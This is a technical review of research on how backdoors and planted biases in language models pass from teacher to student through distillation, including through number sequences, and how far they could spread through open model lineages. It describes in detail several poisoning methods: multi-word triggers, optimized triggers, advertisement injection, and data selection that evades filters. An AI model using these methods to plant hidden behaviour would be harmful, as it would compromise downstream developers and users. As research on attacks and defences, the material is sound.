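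The first five backdoors are a weak test because they often failed even in the teacher. If a backdoor worked 20% of the time in the teacher and a tenth as often in the student, 300 requests would have been too few to detect it in the student. The last row is more convincing because its backdoor worked on nearly every request in the teacher and practically disappeared in the student.

### A trigger made of common words

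The team's own attack, T-MTB (transferable multi-token backdoor), uses a trigger of several words, usually three, that can appear anywhere in the prompt. Each word is common in the data the attacker expects developers to use for distillation, but the three rarely occur together. When planting the backdoor, the attacker removes every clean example that contains any of the words. The words then appear only in poisoned examples, so the teacher probably never learns that a single trigger word should have no effect.

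Suppose the marigold chatbot answered in French only when a message contained "garden", "letter" and "recipe". The invented numbers below give the probability that its reply starts in French.

| Trigger words in the message | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Two | 4% | 4% |
| Three | 95% | 44% |

A developer who asks the teacher about gardens will get a French reply about once in 500 messages and may never notice. Logit distillation, however, trains the student to match that 0.2% probability directly. A student that gives French a probability of only 0.01% has a loss of about 0.004 on the first token. The signal is weak, but it pushes the student in the same direction on thousands of prompts.

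From messages with one trigger word, the student learns that each word multiplies the odds of French by about 20. If the effects combine, a message with all three words has odds of

0.0001 × 20³ = 0.8

which is a probability of 44%. The student has acquired the backdoor without seeing a single message that contained the whole trigger. Words in a real network need not combine this neatly, and De Muri and colleagues don't report the probabilities that would show whether they do.

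### Results for different teachers and students

The team planted two behaviors, complying with harmful requests and answering in French. The table gives the students' results when both the attacker and the developer used Alpaca.

| Teacher and student | Jailbreak ASR | Jailbreak FTR | French ASR | French FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
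| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |

The Llama 2 jailbreak is directly comparable to the six older backdoors because the student, data and test were the same. The new trigger added 20 points, while the older ones added at most 3.

The Mistral student complied with harmful requests just as often without the trigger, so its 20.7% compliance rate reflects a generally unsafe model rather than a surviving backdoor. The backdoored teacher may not have caused this compliance. Distilling a clean Llama 2 teacher into Mistral would show how much of it comes from Mistral itself or from distillation on Alpaca.

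The French backdoor did pass from Llama 2 to Mistral, with an ASR of 68.6% and an FTR of 3.3%. Transfer on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't require a shared base model, whereas transfer through number sequences appears to. French is also the better test of survival in general, since a clean model almost never answers an English prompt in French. However, the French figures for the two Llama pairs are identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

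A safety test without the trigger could make the backdoored teacher look like a better choice than a clean one. Its Llama 3 student complied with 1.9% of harmful requests, while the clean teacher's student complied with about 10%. The attacker had included many refusals in the backdoored teacher's training data to keep the backdoor hidden, and the student seems to have inherited the tendency to refuse.

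The developer's training settings made the French backdoor stronger or weaker but didn't remove it. Using LoRA didn't protect the student, and higher learning rates generally made the backdoor stronger. A high learning rate tends to erode a backdoor in clean fine-tuning, but here the distillation plants it.

### Data the attacker did not expect

T-MTB is designed for an attacker who trains the teacher and can guess which prompts developers will use. Guessing the prompts is plausible because many developers use the same few public datasets. To test a wrong guess, De Muri and colleagues chose trigger words from Alpaca and then distilled the Llama 3 teacher on other data. The second column of the table is the sum of the paper's counts for the three words, divided by the number of prompts.

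| Distillation data | Trigger words per 100 prompts | French ASR | French FTR | Jailbreak ASR | Jailbreak FTR | Compliance with a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 27 | 62.8% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 10% |
| Code | 33 | 50.2% | 1.9% | 8.9% | 2.3% | 9% |
| Real chats (ShareGPT) | 11 | 13.4% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 2.2% | 9% |
| Math | 9 | 10.6% | 0.2% | 24.0% | 15.8% | 20% |

The French backdoor transferred well to the student distilled on code, where the trigger words are common, and poorly to the students distilled on the other two datasets.

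The jailbreak backdoor transferred much less well. On code and real chats, students given the trigger were no more harmful than students of a clean teacher. The trigger still raised their compliance by about 6 points, so a trace of the backdoor may have survived, but an attacker would have gained nothing from it.

An attacker can also draw trigger words from several datasets. Adding words from ShareGPT and the code data raised the jailbreak's ASR on ShareGPT from 7.8% to 59.9%, but lowered it on Alpaca from 23.9% to 16.9%. Adding words from the math data still left the French backdoor's ASR on math at 0.8%.

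The team tested the role of word frequency more directly by removing every Alpaca prompt that contained a trigger word, then putting these prompts back in stages. The more they put back, the stronger both backdoors became in the student. Adding prompts also enlarged the dataset, so keeping its size fixed would have better isolated the effect of word frequency.

The student may have seen over a hundred examples of the target behavior, because all three trigger words appeared together in 128 Alpaca prompts and the French teacher, which had an ASR of 92.1%, presumably answered most of those in French. But when the team put back the prompts with three trigger words first, then those with two, and finally those with one, most of the transfer came from prompts with a single word. These were by far the most numerous, so the result doesn't mean that one such prompt has more effect than a prompt with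 the whole trigger.

### Why probabilities carry more than text

If the explanation based on small probabilities is right, T-MTB should mostly fail when the student learns only from the teacher's text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger of this kind with teachers that refused ordinary requests when it was present. They distilled the teachers on 3,000 prompts from Dolly, a set of general questions. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that the students refused, as judged by another model.

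| Student | Common words, text only | Common words, probabilities | Rare triggers, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% | 10.5–17.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% | 6.5–11.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 85.5% | 41.5–46.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.0% | 56.5% | 17.0–27.0% |

Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities refused at most 6% of the same prompts without the common-word trigger, so most of their refusals with the trigger come from a surviving backdoor. Students that learned only from the teacher's text picked up almost none of the backdoor. Most of the results come from a single training run, but the gap between the two methods is large and appears in all four students.

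The last column, which covers one nonsense word and two arbitrary numbers, qualifies the finding that rare triggers don't transfer. These triggers raised refusals by about 40 points in the larger Gemma student. Mansurov and colleagues started with teachers that refused nearly every triggered prompt, whereas five of the six older backdoors were weak in the teacher. Safety training also already teaches models to refuse, while a jailbreak has to overcome that training. Either difference could explain why rare triggers transferred better here.

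The measured ASR also depends on how the experimenter counts refusals. The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, which none of the students repeated exactly. A search for that sentence would have given every student an ASR of 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts with different wording.

### When the trigger gets into the prompts

Training on text offers much less protection if an attacker can slip the trigger into some of the distillation prompts, because the teacher will then write out the target behavior. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger for a jailbreak backdoor into 2% of the prompts, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both teacher and student. They mainly studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities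 for each next token.

| What the student learns from | ASR | FTR |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Teacher's text and probabilities | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| Teacher's text and probabilities, with the on-policy loss | 53.3% | 16.7% |
| Student's own text and teacher's probabilities (on-policy) | 89.2% | 15.8% |

On-policy distillation transferred the backdoor best, and the third row suggests that its different loss function wasn't the reason. The backdoor also survived when the team discarded every harmful answer the student wrote during training, so the student didn't need to produce the target behavior by chance before learning it.

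The team then altered the teacher's probabilities, which tests the proposed mechanism directly. They took each triggered prompt and the same prompt without the trigger, averaged the teacher's log-probabilities for the two, and trained the student on

(ℓ_clean + ℓ_triggered) / 2

in both cases. This left the student's ASR and FTR almost equal, so the difference in the teacher's probabilities had indeed been carrying the backdoor. The experiment used whole triggers and not single words, so it supports the general idea behind T-MTB without confirming that the effects of separate words add up.

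If triggered prompts are in the data, the student might learn the backdoor from them with little help from the teacher's probabilities. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (*Inherited or Learned?*, 2026) tested this with a rare two-letter trigger in 150 of 3,000 prompts. Their controls were students trained on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and a fixed refusal for the triggered ones. The researchers measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average refusal rate with six other two-letter strings.

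When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, the Llama students scored 0.91 with a teacher and 0.89 without one, and the Gemma students scored 0.81 and 0.77, so the 150 poisoned examples alone were enough to create the backdoor in these students. The Qwen student, the smallest at 0.5 billion parameters, scored 0.51 with a teacher and only 0.01 without one. The teacher also mattered for the Llama and Gemma students when the trigger appeared at random positions.

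Tests with other two-letter strings showed that one group of Qwen teachers had learned to react to almost any strange ending, which the usual measures would have missed. These teachers refused 99.5% of prompts that ended in the trigger and 99.0% of those that ended in another string. Their students refused 95.0% and 43.7% respectively, so distillation slightly lowered the ASR but made the backdoor much more specific to the trigger.

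### Triggers optimized with a practice student

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, search for a trigger that survives distillation instead of choosing common words. The attacker trains a small practice student alongside the teacher and repeatedly changes the trigger to whatever works best on that student. This requires more knowledge than T-MTB, because the attacker has to know the dataset the developer will use and the general type of model, though not the exact student.

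The models sorted text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews or real and fake news. On five such tasks, the real students had ASRs between 60% and almost 100%. On product reviews, the ASR of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students.

These rates probably overstate what the students inherited. The search tends to select words that already push a classifier toward the target label, and Cheng and colleagues report that the trigger stays active even when the teacher is clean. BadMerging's optimized patch also pushed classifiers toward the target label before anyone planted a backdoor. In one test, the student's ASR ranged from about 50% to 90%, depending on how much it learned from the teacher, and students that learned nothing from it seem to have been near the bottom of that range. Without the ASR from a clean teacher for every task, it is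 hard to separate the planted behavior from a student's existing weakness.

### Bias that grows from teacher to student

An attacker can avoid the problem of rare triggers by using an ordinary task as the trigger. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, poisoned 25 of the 10,000 examples used to tune a teacher, so that its summaries of product reviews advertised a fictional company. A developer who wants a student to summarize reviews will ask the teacher for such summaries, and they will contain the advertisements.

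This attacker could be a contractor who writes tuning examples. They don't train the teacher or know which models anyone will use, but they need a sample of the prompts that developers will later use for the targeted task. For a second version of the attack, meant to spread advertisements to as many tasks as possible, the team poisoned 50 examples drawn from all the student's tasks.

The table shows how often the models advertised the company after distillation on the teacher's text. The first two columns of results are for the attack on review summaries, and the last two are for the broad attack.

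| Teacher and student | Summaries, teacher | Summaries, student | Unseen tasks, teacher | Unseen tasks, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B | 69.4% | 76.9% | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2 14B to Qwen2 7B | 93.2% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2 14B to Gemma 2 2B | 93.2% | 97.2% | 1.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B to Qwen2 7B | 55.6% | 74.6% | 4.4% | 44.8% |

Clean Gemma teachers and students never mentioned the company. In the attack on summaries, the poisoned students advertised the company in at most 0.2% of their answers to other tasks, so summarization worked as a precise trigger. The behavior also passed between Gemma and Qwen in both directions.

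Some of the rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is probably real, because the rate rose in every pair and for five other planted biases, such as links to a phishing site and insecure code. But the three runs varied by about as much as the rise itself, so it could be due to chance.

The much larger growth on unseen tasks is probably due to the amount of poison each model was trained on. In the broad attack, the first teacher was trained on 10,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned. It then put advertisements into 69.2% of its answers on the distillation tasks, so about 3,500 of the student's 5,000 training examples contained one. A model trained mostly on answers with advertisements is more likely to learn to include one in every answer.

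The same multiplication should make the attack easier to detect in the student's data than in the teacher's. Chaudhari and colleagues found that perplexity filters, bias detectors and an AI rater failed to identify the teacher's poisoned examples. But in the distillation data, even the narrow attack would have put the company's name in roughly 350 of the 500 review summaries, so a count of unusual names could reveal it. Counting names wouldn't catch a bias with no fixed wording, such as one that made the models suggest a meat dish whenever they summarized reviews of a recipe.

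## Distillation on unrelated data: number sequences that carry a backdoor

In most of these distillation experiments, the prompts contained words from the trigger or the teacher's answers contained the advertisement. But a student can also pick up a backdoor from lists of numbers, which contain neither the trigger nor the target behavior. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French after a female name. Students trained only on these teachers' numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such names. In a similar experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, students trained only on number sequences from a teacher with a refusal backdoor did not acquire the backdoor at all.

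### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They then filtered the answers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. They never gave the copy the instruction about owls, but it became more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal.

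*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) followed the same procedure and kept an answer only if it consisted of positive whole numbers below 1,000 with a consistent separator. A teacher model that prefers owls has no obvious way to mention them in such a list.

The effect can be large, but it varies widely between runs and models. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for owls raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's preference for owls from 1.1% to 30.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points between runs. The same method hardly changed a Llama model's preference for cats. Number sequences from a malicious teacher made the Qwen student give malicious answers 29.5% of the time, while the original model never did.

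### Why copying numbers can change other behavior

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step. If the student then takes a small step toward the teacher's outputs, on any data, that step can't move it away from what the teacher learned.

The reason is short. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J record how much each output on the number prompts changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by JΔ_T. A student that reduces its squared distance from these outputs takes the step

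Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

and the inner product of the two weight changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

The teacher's step went in the direction that lowered its training loss fastest. A small student step within 90 degrees of that direction can't raise that loss, whatever the prompts were about.

Suppose a model has two weights, and its output on a number prompt rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second. Training the teacher to prefer owls changes its weights by (2, 1), which raises this output by 4. With η = 0.1, a student trained to match the output moves by 0.1 × 4 × (1, 2) = (0.4, 0.8). The inner product of this move with the teacher's change is positive (1.6), so the student has moved partly toward the owl preference.

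A student with a different base might have an output whose gradient with respect to its weights is (1, −3). Training it on the same rise of 4 would move its weights by (0.4, −1.2). Even if a love of owls lay in the same weight direction in both models, the inner product of that direction with the student's step would be −0.4, so the student would move away from loving owls. The guarantee depends on the same J determining both how the teacher's outputs changed and how the student responds.

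The theorem holds whatever the teacher learned, so it covers backdoors too. But it gives only the direction of one small training step, and real training takes thousands of larger ones. A backdoored teacher's loss also includes the ordinary prompts it should answer in English, so the student could get closer to the teacher without answering in French. And if the student learns from sampled text instead of probabilities, it takes the same step only on average, with a lot of noise.

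### Teacher and student need the same base

The experiments with numbers agree with the theorem about the shared base. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the original preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Liu and colleagues tested all nine teacher-student pairs of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. Students that shared the teacher's base named the owl in 6.8% to 29.3% of answers. The others named it in 0.8% to 2.1%, even though the researchers had picked, for each pair, the quarter of the number sequences that looked most likely to pass the preference to that student.

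Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the signal comes from accidental connections in the weights, unrelated to the meaning of owls or numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times larger in Gemma and 1.3 times larger in Llama, whereas noise should have masked a signal that came from meaningful associations. The result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because noise could also have made the models easier to influence in some other way.

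A developer who fine-tunes an open model on outputs from someone else's version of that model meets this condition, so it limits the danger less than it might seem.

### A French backdoor passed through numbers

Dubiński and colleagues planted their backdoor in Qwen3.5-9B by fine-tuning. In the training data, 226 prompts with female names had French answers, while 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name had English answers. They trained three teachers with different random seeds. On average, the teachers answered 95.5% of prompts with female names in French, and they never used French on other prompts.

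Each teacher then continued 200,000 short lists of numbers. The team discarded answers that the original model would have given too, and kept the half of the remainder that was most characteristic of the teacher. They scored each answer r by

log P_teacher(r) − log P_original(r)

This left about 90,000 sequences. A developer would have no reason to select data this way, though an attacker who supplies the data could.

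The students were fresh copies of Qwen3.5-9B. They learned from the teacher's probabilities, but only for the 29 tokens that can occur in a valid list of numbers. Training therefore never directly compared the two models' probabilities for French words. De Muri and colleagues' composite trigger works because the student copies the teacher's slight tendency to show the target behavior on ordinary prompts, and these students could not learn the backdoor that way.

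The table gives the share of French answers after 16 passes over the data. The last two columns show how much a female name, compared with a male one, raises the log-probability of a French answer relative to an English one.

| Run | Names the teacher trained on | New names | New prompt template | Student's log-probability gap | Teacher's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 10.0 | 35.3 |
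| 2 | 16.8% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 10.5 | 41.5 |
| 3 | 38.8% | 36.8% | 28.2% | 15.6 | 49.5 |
| Average | 23.5% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 12.0 | 42.1 |

The students never answered in French when given male names or no names. The male names are a strong control because they show that the students had learned the rule, not just a general tendency to answer in French. The rule also carried over to female names that were not in the teacher's training data, so the trigger seems to be female names in general rather than a memorized list.

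Transfer depended heavily on which weights the team trained. The main runs trained both teacher and student with rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers only. When the team applied the same LoRA to all layers, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1.0%, and with rank-1 LoRA on all layers it was 3.5%. The team suggests that transfer weakens as the number of trainable parameters grows, and concedes that restricting LoRA to the attention layers isn't standard practice.

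The backdoor also passed through the numbers without the teacher's probabilities, but it took 4.5 million sequences. The only student in this test first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the last checkpoint, again with no French after male names. This run doesn't isolate the effect of removing the probabilities, because the team also changed the teacher and the student's LoRA settings.

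### Why the refusal backdoor didn't pass

Mansurov and colleagues used both number sequences and general questions to distill a teacher containing their refusal backdoor. For comparison, they also distilled other teachers that they had trained on two multiple-choice benchmarks. They conclude that distillation on sampled numbers transfers benchmark knowledge but not a backdoor.

The table compares the two backdoor experiments. For Mansurov and colleagues, it gives the range over four students and four triggers.

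| | Dubiński, probabilities | Dubiński, numbers only | Mansurov, probabilities | Mansurov, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Qwen3.5, 9B | Qwen3.5, 9B | Qwen3 and Gemma, 0.6B to 4B | Qwen3 and Gemma, 0.6B to 4B |
| Trigger | female name | female name | nonsense word, number or common words | nonsense word, number or common words |
| Target behavior | French | French | refusal | refusal |
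| Number sequences | 90,000 | 4.5 million | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Weights trained | small LoRA | small LoRA | all | all |
| With trigger | 23.5% | 17.0% at best | 2.0–35.0% | 0.0–5.5% |
| Without trigger | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5–3.5% | 0.0–2.0% |

The amount of data could explain the failure by itself. Mansurov and colleagues' students trained on 3,000 sequences for three epochs, or 9,000 examples in total. Dubiński and colleagues' student trained on nearly 400 times as many before it gave any French answers, so stopping that run at 9,000 examples would also have suggested that the backdoor didn't transfer.

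*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the problem as recovering the teacher's hidden change from noisy measurements. Under this view, errors that are almost invisible in a single training step can dominate the final result, which fits the long delay before the French answers appeared.

Training all the weights probably made transfer harder too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that full fine-tuning failed to transfer animal preferences in a Qwen, a Llama and an OLMo model, while LoRA succeeded in all three. But full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer, if Mansurov and colleagues are right that it transferred benchmark knowledge.

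The trigger may also matter, though neither team tested the other's trigger. A model already has a concept of female names, so a teacher can learn the French rule by connecting two things it knows. It has no concept for a nonsense word, and might learn that trigger through changes that barely affect how it writes numbers.

The 35.0% in the table may have an explanation other than transfer through unrelated numbers. These students matched the teacher's 1,000 most likely tokens at each position, which could include the first words of a refusal. The trigger in this case was also a number, 86465, and parts of it would have appeared in many of the prompts. With the common-word trigger, which worked best on general questions, the same student's refusal rate stayed at 2.0%.

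The benchmark result is also less solid than the contrast suggests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the smallest Qwen student scored 29.8% after training on numbers from the benchmark teacher and 28.3% after training on numbers from a clean one, a difference of three questions out of 198. The evidence from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, is much stronger, since the same student scored 56.3% with the benchmark teacher and 47.4% with the clean one. But the two Gemma students' scores on ARC-Challenge hardly changed, and the clean-teacher control covers only the smallest Qwen model.

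Some of the ARC gain might come from learning the answer format rather than science, since the teacher had practiced giving a single letter. Dubiński and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text learned to answer with four numbers every time, which the original model almost never did, but its predictions were worthless. Another student, trained with the teacher's probabilities, learned part of the actual task.

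The results of the two experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. To find out what explains the difference, someone could train the French and refusal backdoors into the same model, use 90,000 sequences for each, and vary only which of the student's weights to train.

### One vector, a few tokens or a slow drift

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for subliminal learning, mostly based on experiments in which a student model picks up its teacher's preference for an animal. A backdoor is a harder case because the student has to learn both the behavior and when to show it.

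Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of values that pushes a model's behavior in some direction when added to its internal activations. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average, and found that training moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Removing this shift from the teacher while it wrote the number sequences prevented almost all of the transfer. When an animal's vector couldn't change the model's preference directly, the preference for that animal generally didn't transfer either.

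Such a vector changes how a model with a preference for owls answers questions about animals, but it also changes the model's number lists in ways specific to that model. Filtering the lists doesn't remove these side effects. A student with the same base model can reproduce them by learning the vector, and it then acquires the preference for owls too.

At first sight, this can't explain a backdoor, because a fixed vector is the same for every prompt. But later layers of the network aren't linear. Suppose the model's preference for French is

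max(0, n + v − 1)

where n is 1 if the prompt contains a female name and 0 otherwise, and v is the contribution of the vector. With v = 0, the preference is zero for both kinds of prompt. With v = 1, it is 1 after a female name and still 0 without one. The fixed vector has switched on a conditional behavior by using something that the model already computes.

Real models can do this. In the run with 4.5 million sequences, Dubiński and colleagues used the original model plus a single steering vector as the teacher, and the student answered in French only after female names. This shows that a vector can carry a backdoor, but not that the students in the main runs learned a vector, since their teachers had LoRA changes throughout the attention layers.

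There is also evidence that a single vector doesn't always explain what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe tried to train a steering vector directly on the numbers. It worked when the teacher had been steered with a vector but failed when the teacher had followed a written instruction, the case that Blank and colleagues explain with a vector. The two teams used different models and training settings, so the disagreement is unresolved. Dubiński and colleagues found that the best vector for the random-network task matched their student on familiar kinds of input but did much worse on new ones, so the student had learned more than that vector captured.

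Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the signal in the data to a small number of "divergence tokens", positions at which teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. As Blank and colleagues point out, this locates the signal but doesn't explain how it changes the student. The finding is compatible with a backdoor, since a backdoored teacher may also choose a different number at some positions. But it doesn't explain why the student speaks French after one set of names and not another.

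Liu and colleagues describe the process as drift. Each number sequence pushes the student slightly along a direction that corresponds to the trait, and the pushes add up. They start from an identity about text r written by the biased teacher:

E[ log P_biased(r) − log P_neutral(r) ] = KL(biased ‖ neutral) ≥ 0

On average, then, a biased teacher's text is more likely under the bias than without it, although any single sequence may be less likely. In their tests, a sequence's score correlated only weakly with its effect in one training step, between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted the data into ten groups by score and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of that rise would occur with any noisy data that is averaged, but the rise is consistent with the need for many examples.

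The identity also holds for a backdoored teacher if the original model replaces the neutral prompt. It then describes the score that Dubiński and colleagues used to select their data. However, Liu and colleagues measured drift along one direction without any trigger. To test a backdoor, they would have to measure drift separately on prompts with and without a female name.

Only the vector account, therefore, includes a demonstrated way to make the behavior conditional. The drift account better explains why transfer is slow. Both could easily be true if the student drifts toward a vector.

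### Whether filtering the data helps

In the number experiments, filtering has already removed everything except numbers, so nothing suspicious is left to remove. Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to identify the hidden trait from the data, but the models failed. Hadley and Gultepe examined the original model's activations and gradients as it read the numbers. They found no sign of the trait in the activations, and some sign in the gradients if the teacher had been steered with a vector. Even then, they needed a list of candidate traits to compare against. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, but a developer can't do that to useful text or code.

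In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that filtering also fails for ordinary text. They told a teacher model to love some target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary instructions concisely. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target or that an AI judge rated as even slightly favorable to it. Students trained on the remaining answers, including students from other model families, still named the target as their favorite.

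The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data from a Gemma teacher. The judge in the third column was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. Students trained on clean data almost never named the target.

| Target | A random 10% removed | Judge's suspects removed | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
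| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the answers, although the teacher had written all of them under the biased instruction. Paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, a larger drop than the team's description of "marginal reductions" suggests. But the team found that none of the eleven defenses worked consistently.

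This attack probably works differently from the number sequences, since it needs no shared base model and survives rewriting. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models of all families learn similar associations between writing styles and subjects. One answer that the judge removed from the British data mentioned "bin liners", and other answers may have contained subtler cues. The attack also worked better on open-ended prompts, which give a teacher more room for style. The effect was much weaker when the team tried to produce it with a steering vector.

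The team also made a version with a trigger. A model biased toward Reagan rewrote the prompts, a model biased toward Catholicism answered them, and the team filtered out references to both. Students trained on equal amounts of this data and clean data favored Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz. Questions about the United States also had an effect, but a smaller one, so the trigger was somewhat imprecise. This backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. It is less surprising than the French one because the rewritten prompts still carried some trace of the trigger.

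Diluting the data may work better than filtering it. In tests with Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary backdoors, perhaps because clean text rarely contains their trigger, whereas every clean answer here teaches the student a neutral style.

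Testing the finished model helps detect a preference that is always active. When the researchers asked student models about their favorite things, a judge noticed something odd in every test of the pro-Reagan models, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on models with a trigger.

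## How far one compromised model can spread through its descendants

Any descendant of a popular open model could inherit a backdoor from it. Public records show that these model families have many members but mostly span few generations, so a compromised base model could reach far more models than a compromised derivative could. How much of the planted behavior would survive is much less certain. In one experiment with chains of ten student models, a harmless planted preference still appeared at the end of the chain at about a fifth of its original rate.

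### The recorded family tree

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, lets developers name the model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to map 1.86 million models. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 18 children. Five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized, which means the same weights were stored with fewer bits per number to save memory. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, but the family still grew to 147 models over five generations.

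Most fine-tuned models are one step from the start of their family. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links, 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three. Each model in this part of the data has only one parent, so the chain counts also give the number of models with a recorded grandparent or great-grandparent. About 79% of the fine-tuned models were one step from the start, 16% were two steps away and 6% were three or more. These figures leave out adapters, quantized copies and merges, so a chain that passes through one of those looks shorter than it is. When the team counted every kind of derivation, some chains were nearly 40 generations long.

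Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected 2,556,240 model records in February 2026 and found a usable parent for 750,495 of them. After cleaning the data, they had a network of 685,139 models, including the base models. The table shows how developers made the derived models. An adapter here is a LoRA addition that developers publish separately and users load on top of the base model.

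| Type | Models | Share of derived models | What happens to the parent's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | 41% | they stay fixed and gain a small addition |
| Fine-tuned model | 243,502 | 37% | training changes them |
| Quantized copy | 124,908 | 19% | they lose some precision |
| Merge | 14,455 | 2% | they mix with other models' weights |

So about 60% of the derived models keep their parent's weights intact or nearly intact. That should help a backdoor in the parent survive, although an adapter can counteract it and these records don't show how the models behave. Merges, which dilute a backdoor most directly, are rare. The categories don't include distillation, so the tree leaves out student models trained only on another model's outputs.

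A few base models account for a large part of the tree because children are very unevenly distributed. Among models with at least five children, the number of children k roughly follows a power law, with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.92). The share of models with at least k children therefore falls as k^(−0.92), so models with at least ten times as many children are only about eight times as rare. Fewer than 5% of derived models had any recorded descendants. Even when one did, developers usually kept building on its parent instead in the 90 days after the derived model's release.

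An attacker who uploads a backdoored fine-tune will therefore probably reach only the people who download it. Compromising a leading base model would reach far more people, but is presumably much harder.

The largest connected group in the network contains 299,490 models, or 44% of the total. One backdoor could reach only part of this group, because merges join separate families and inheritance runs only from parent to child. For example, GPT-2 and BERT are both in the group, but a backdoor in one wouldn't spread to the other.

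Attackers could also target the companies and volunteers who repackage models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of developers who quantize and adapt other people's models. In the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that publishes quantized versions of other developers' models, had 16.4% of all downloads of models created that year, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. Someone who took over such an account could reach users of many model families without compromising the original developers.

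### Missing parents and missing methods

The 750,495 models with a recorded parent make up 29% of the records that Wei and colleagues collected. The other 71% include both original models and models with an unnamed parent. The records don't distinguish between the two, so the rate of missing parentage is unknown. Longpre and colleagues found that the site's metadata often lacked such details and paid annotators to fill them in for 2,875 of the most downloaded models.

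Even when a model's parent is known, the record often omits the method used to derive the model. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that developers had left more than half of the method and license fields empty across 317,133 language models. The team trained classifiers to fill the gaps from each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of chains with a known sequence of methods from 31,795 to 131,788, although the new labels are predictions and some will be wrong.

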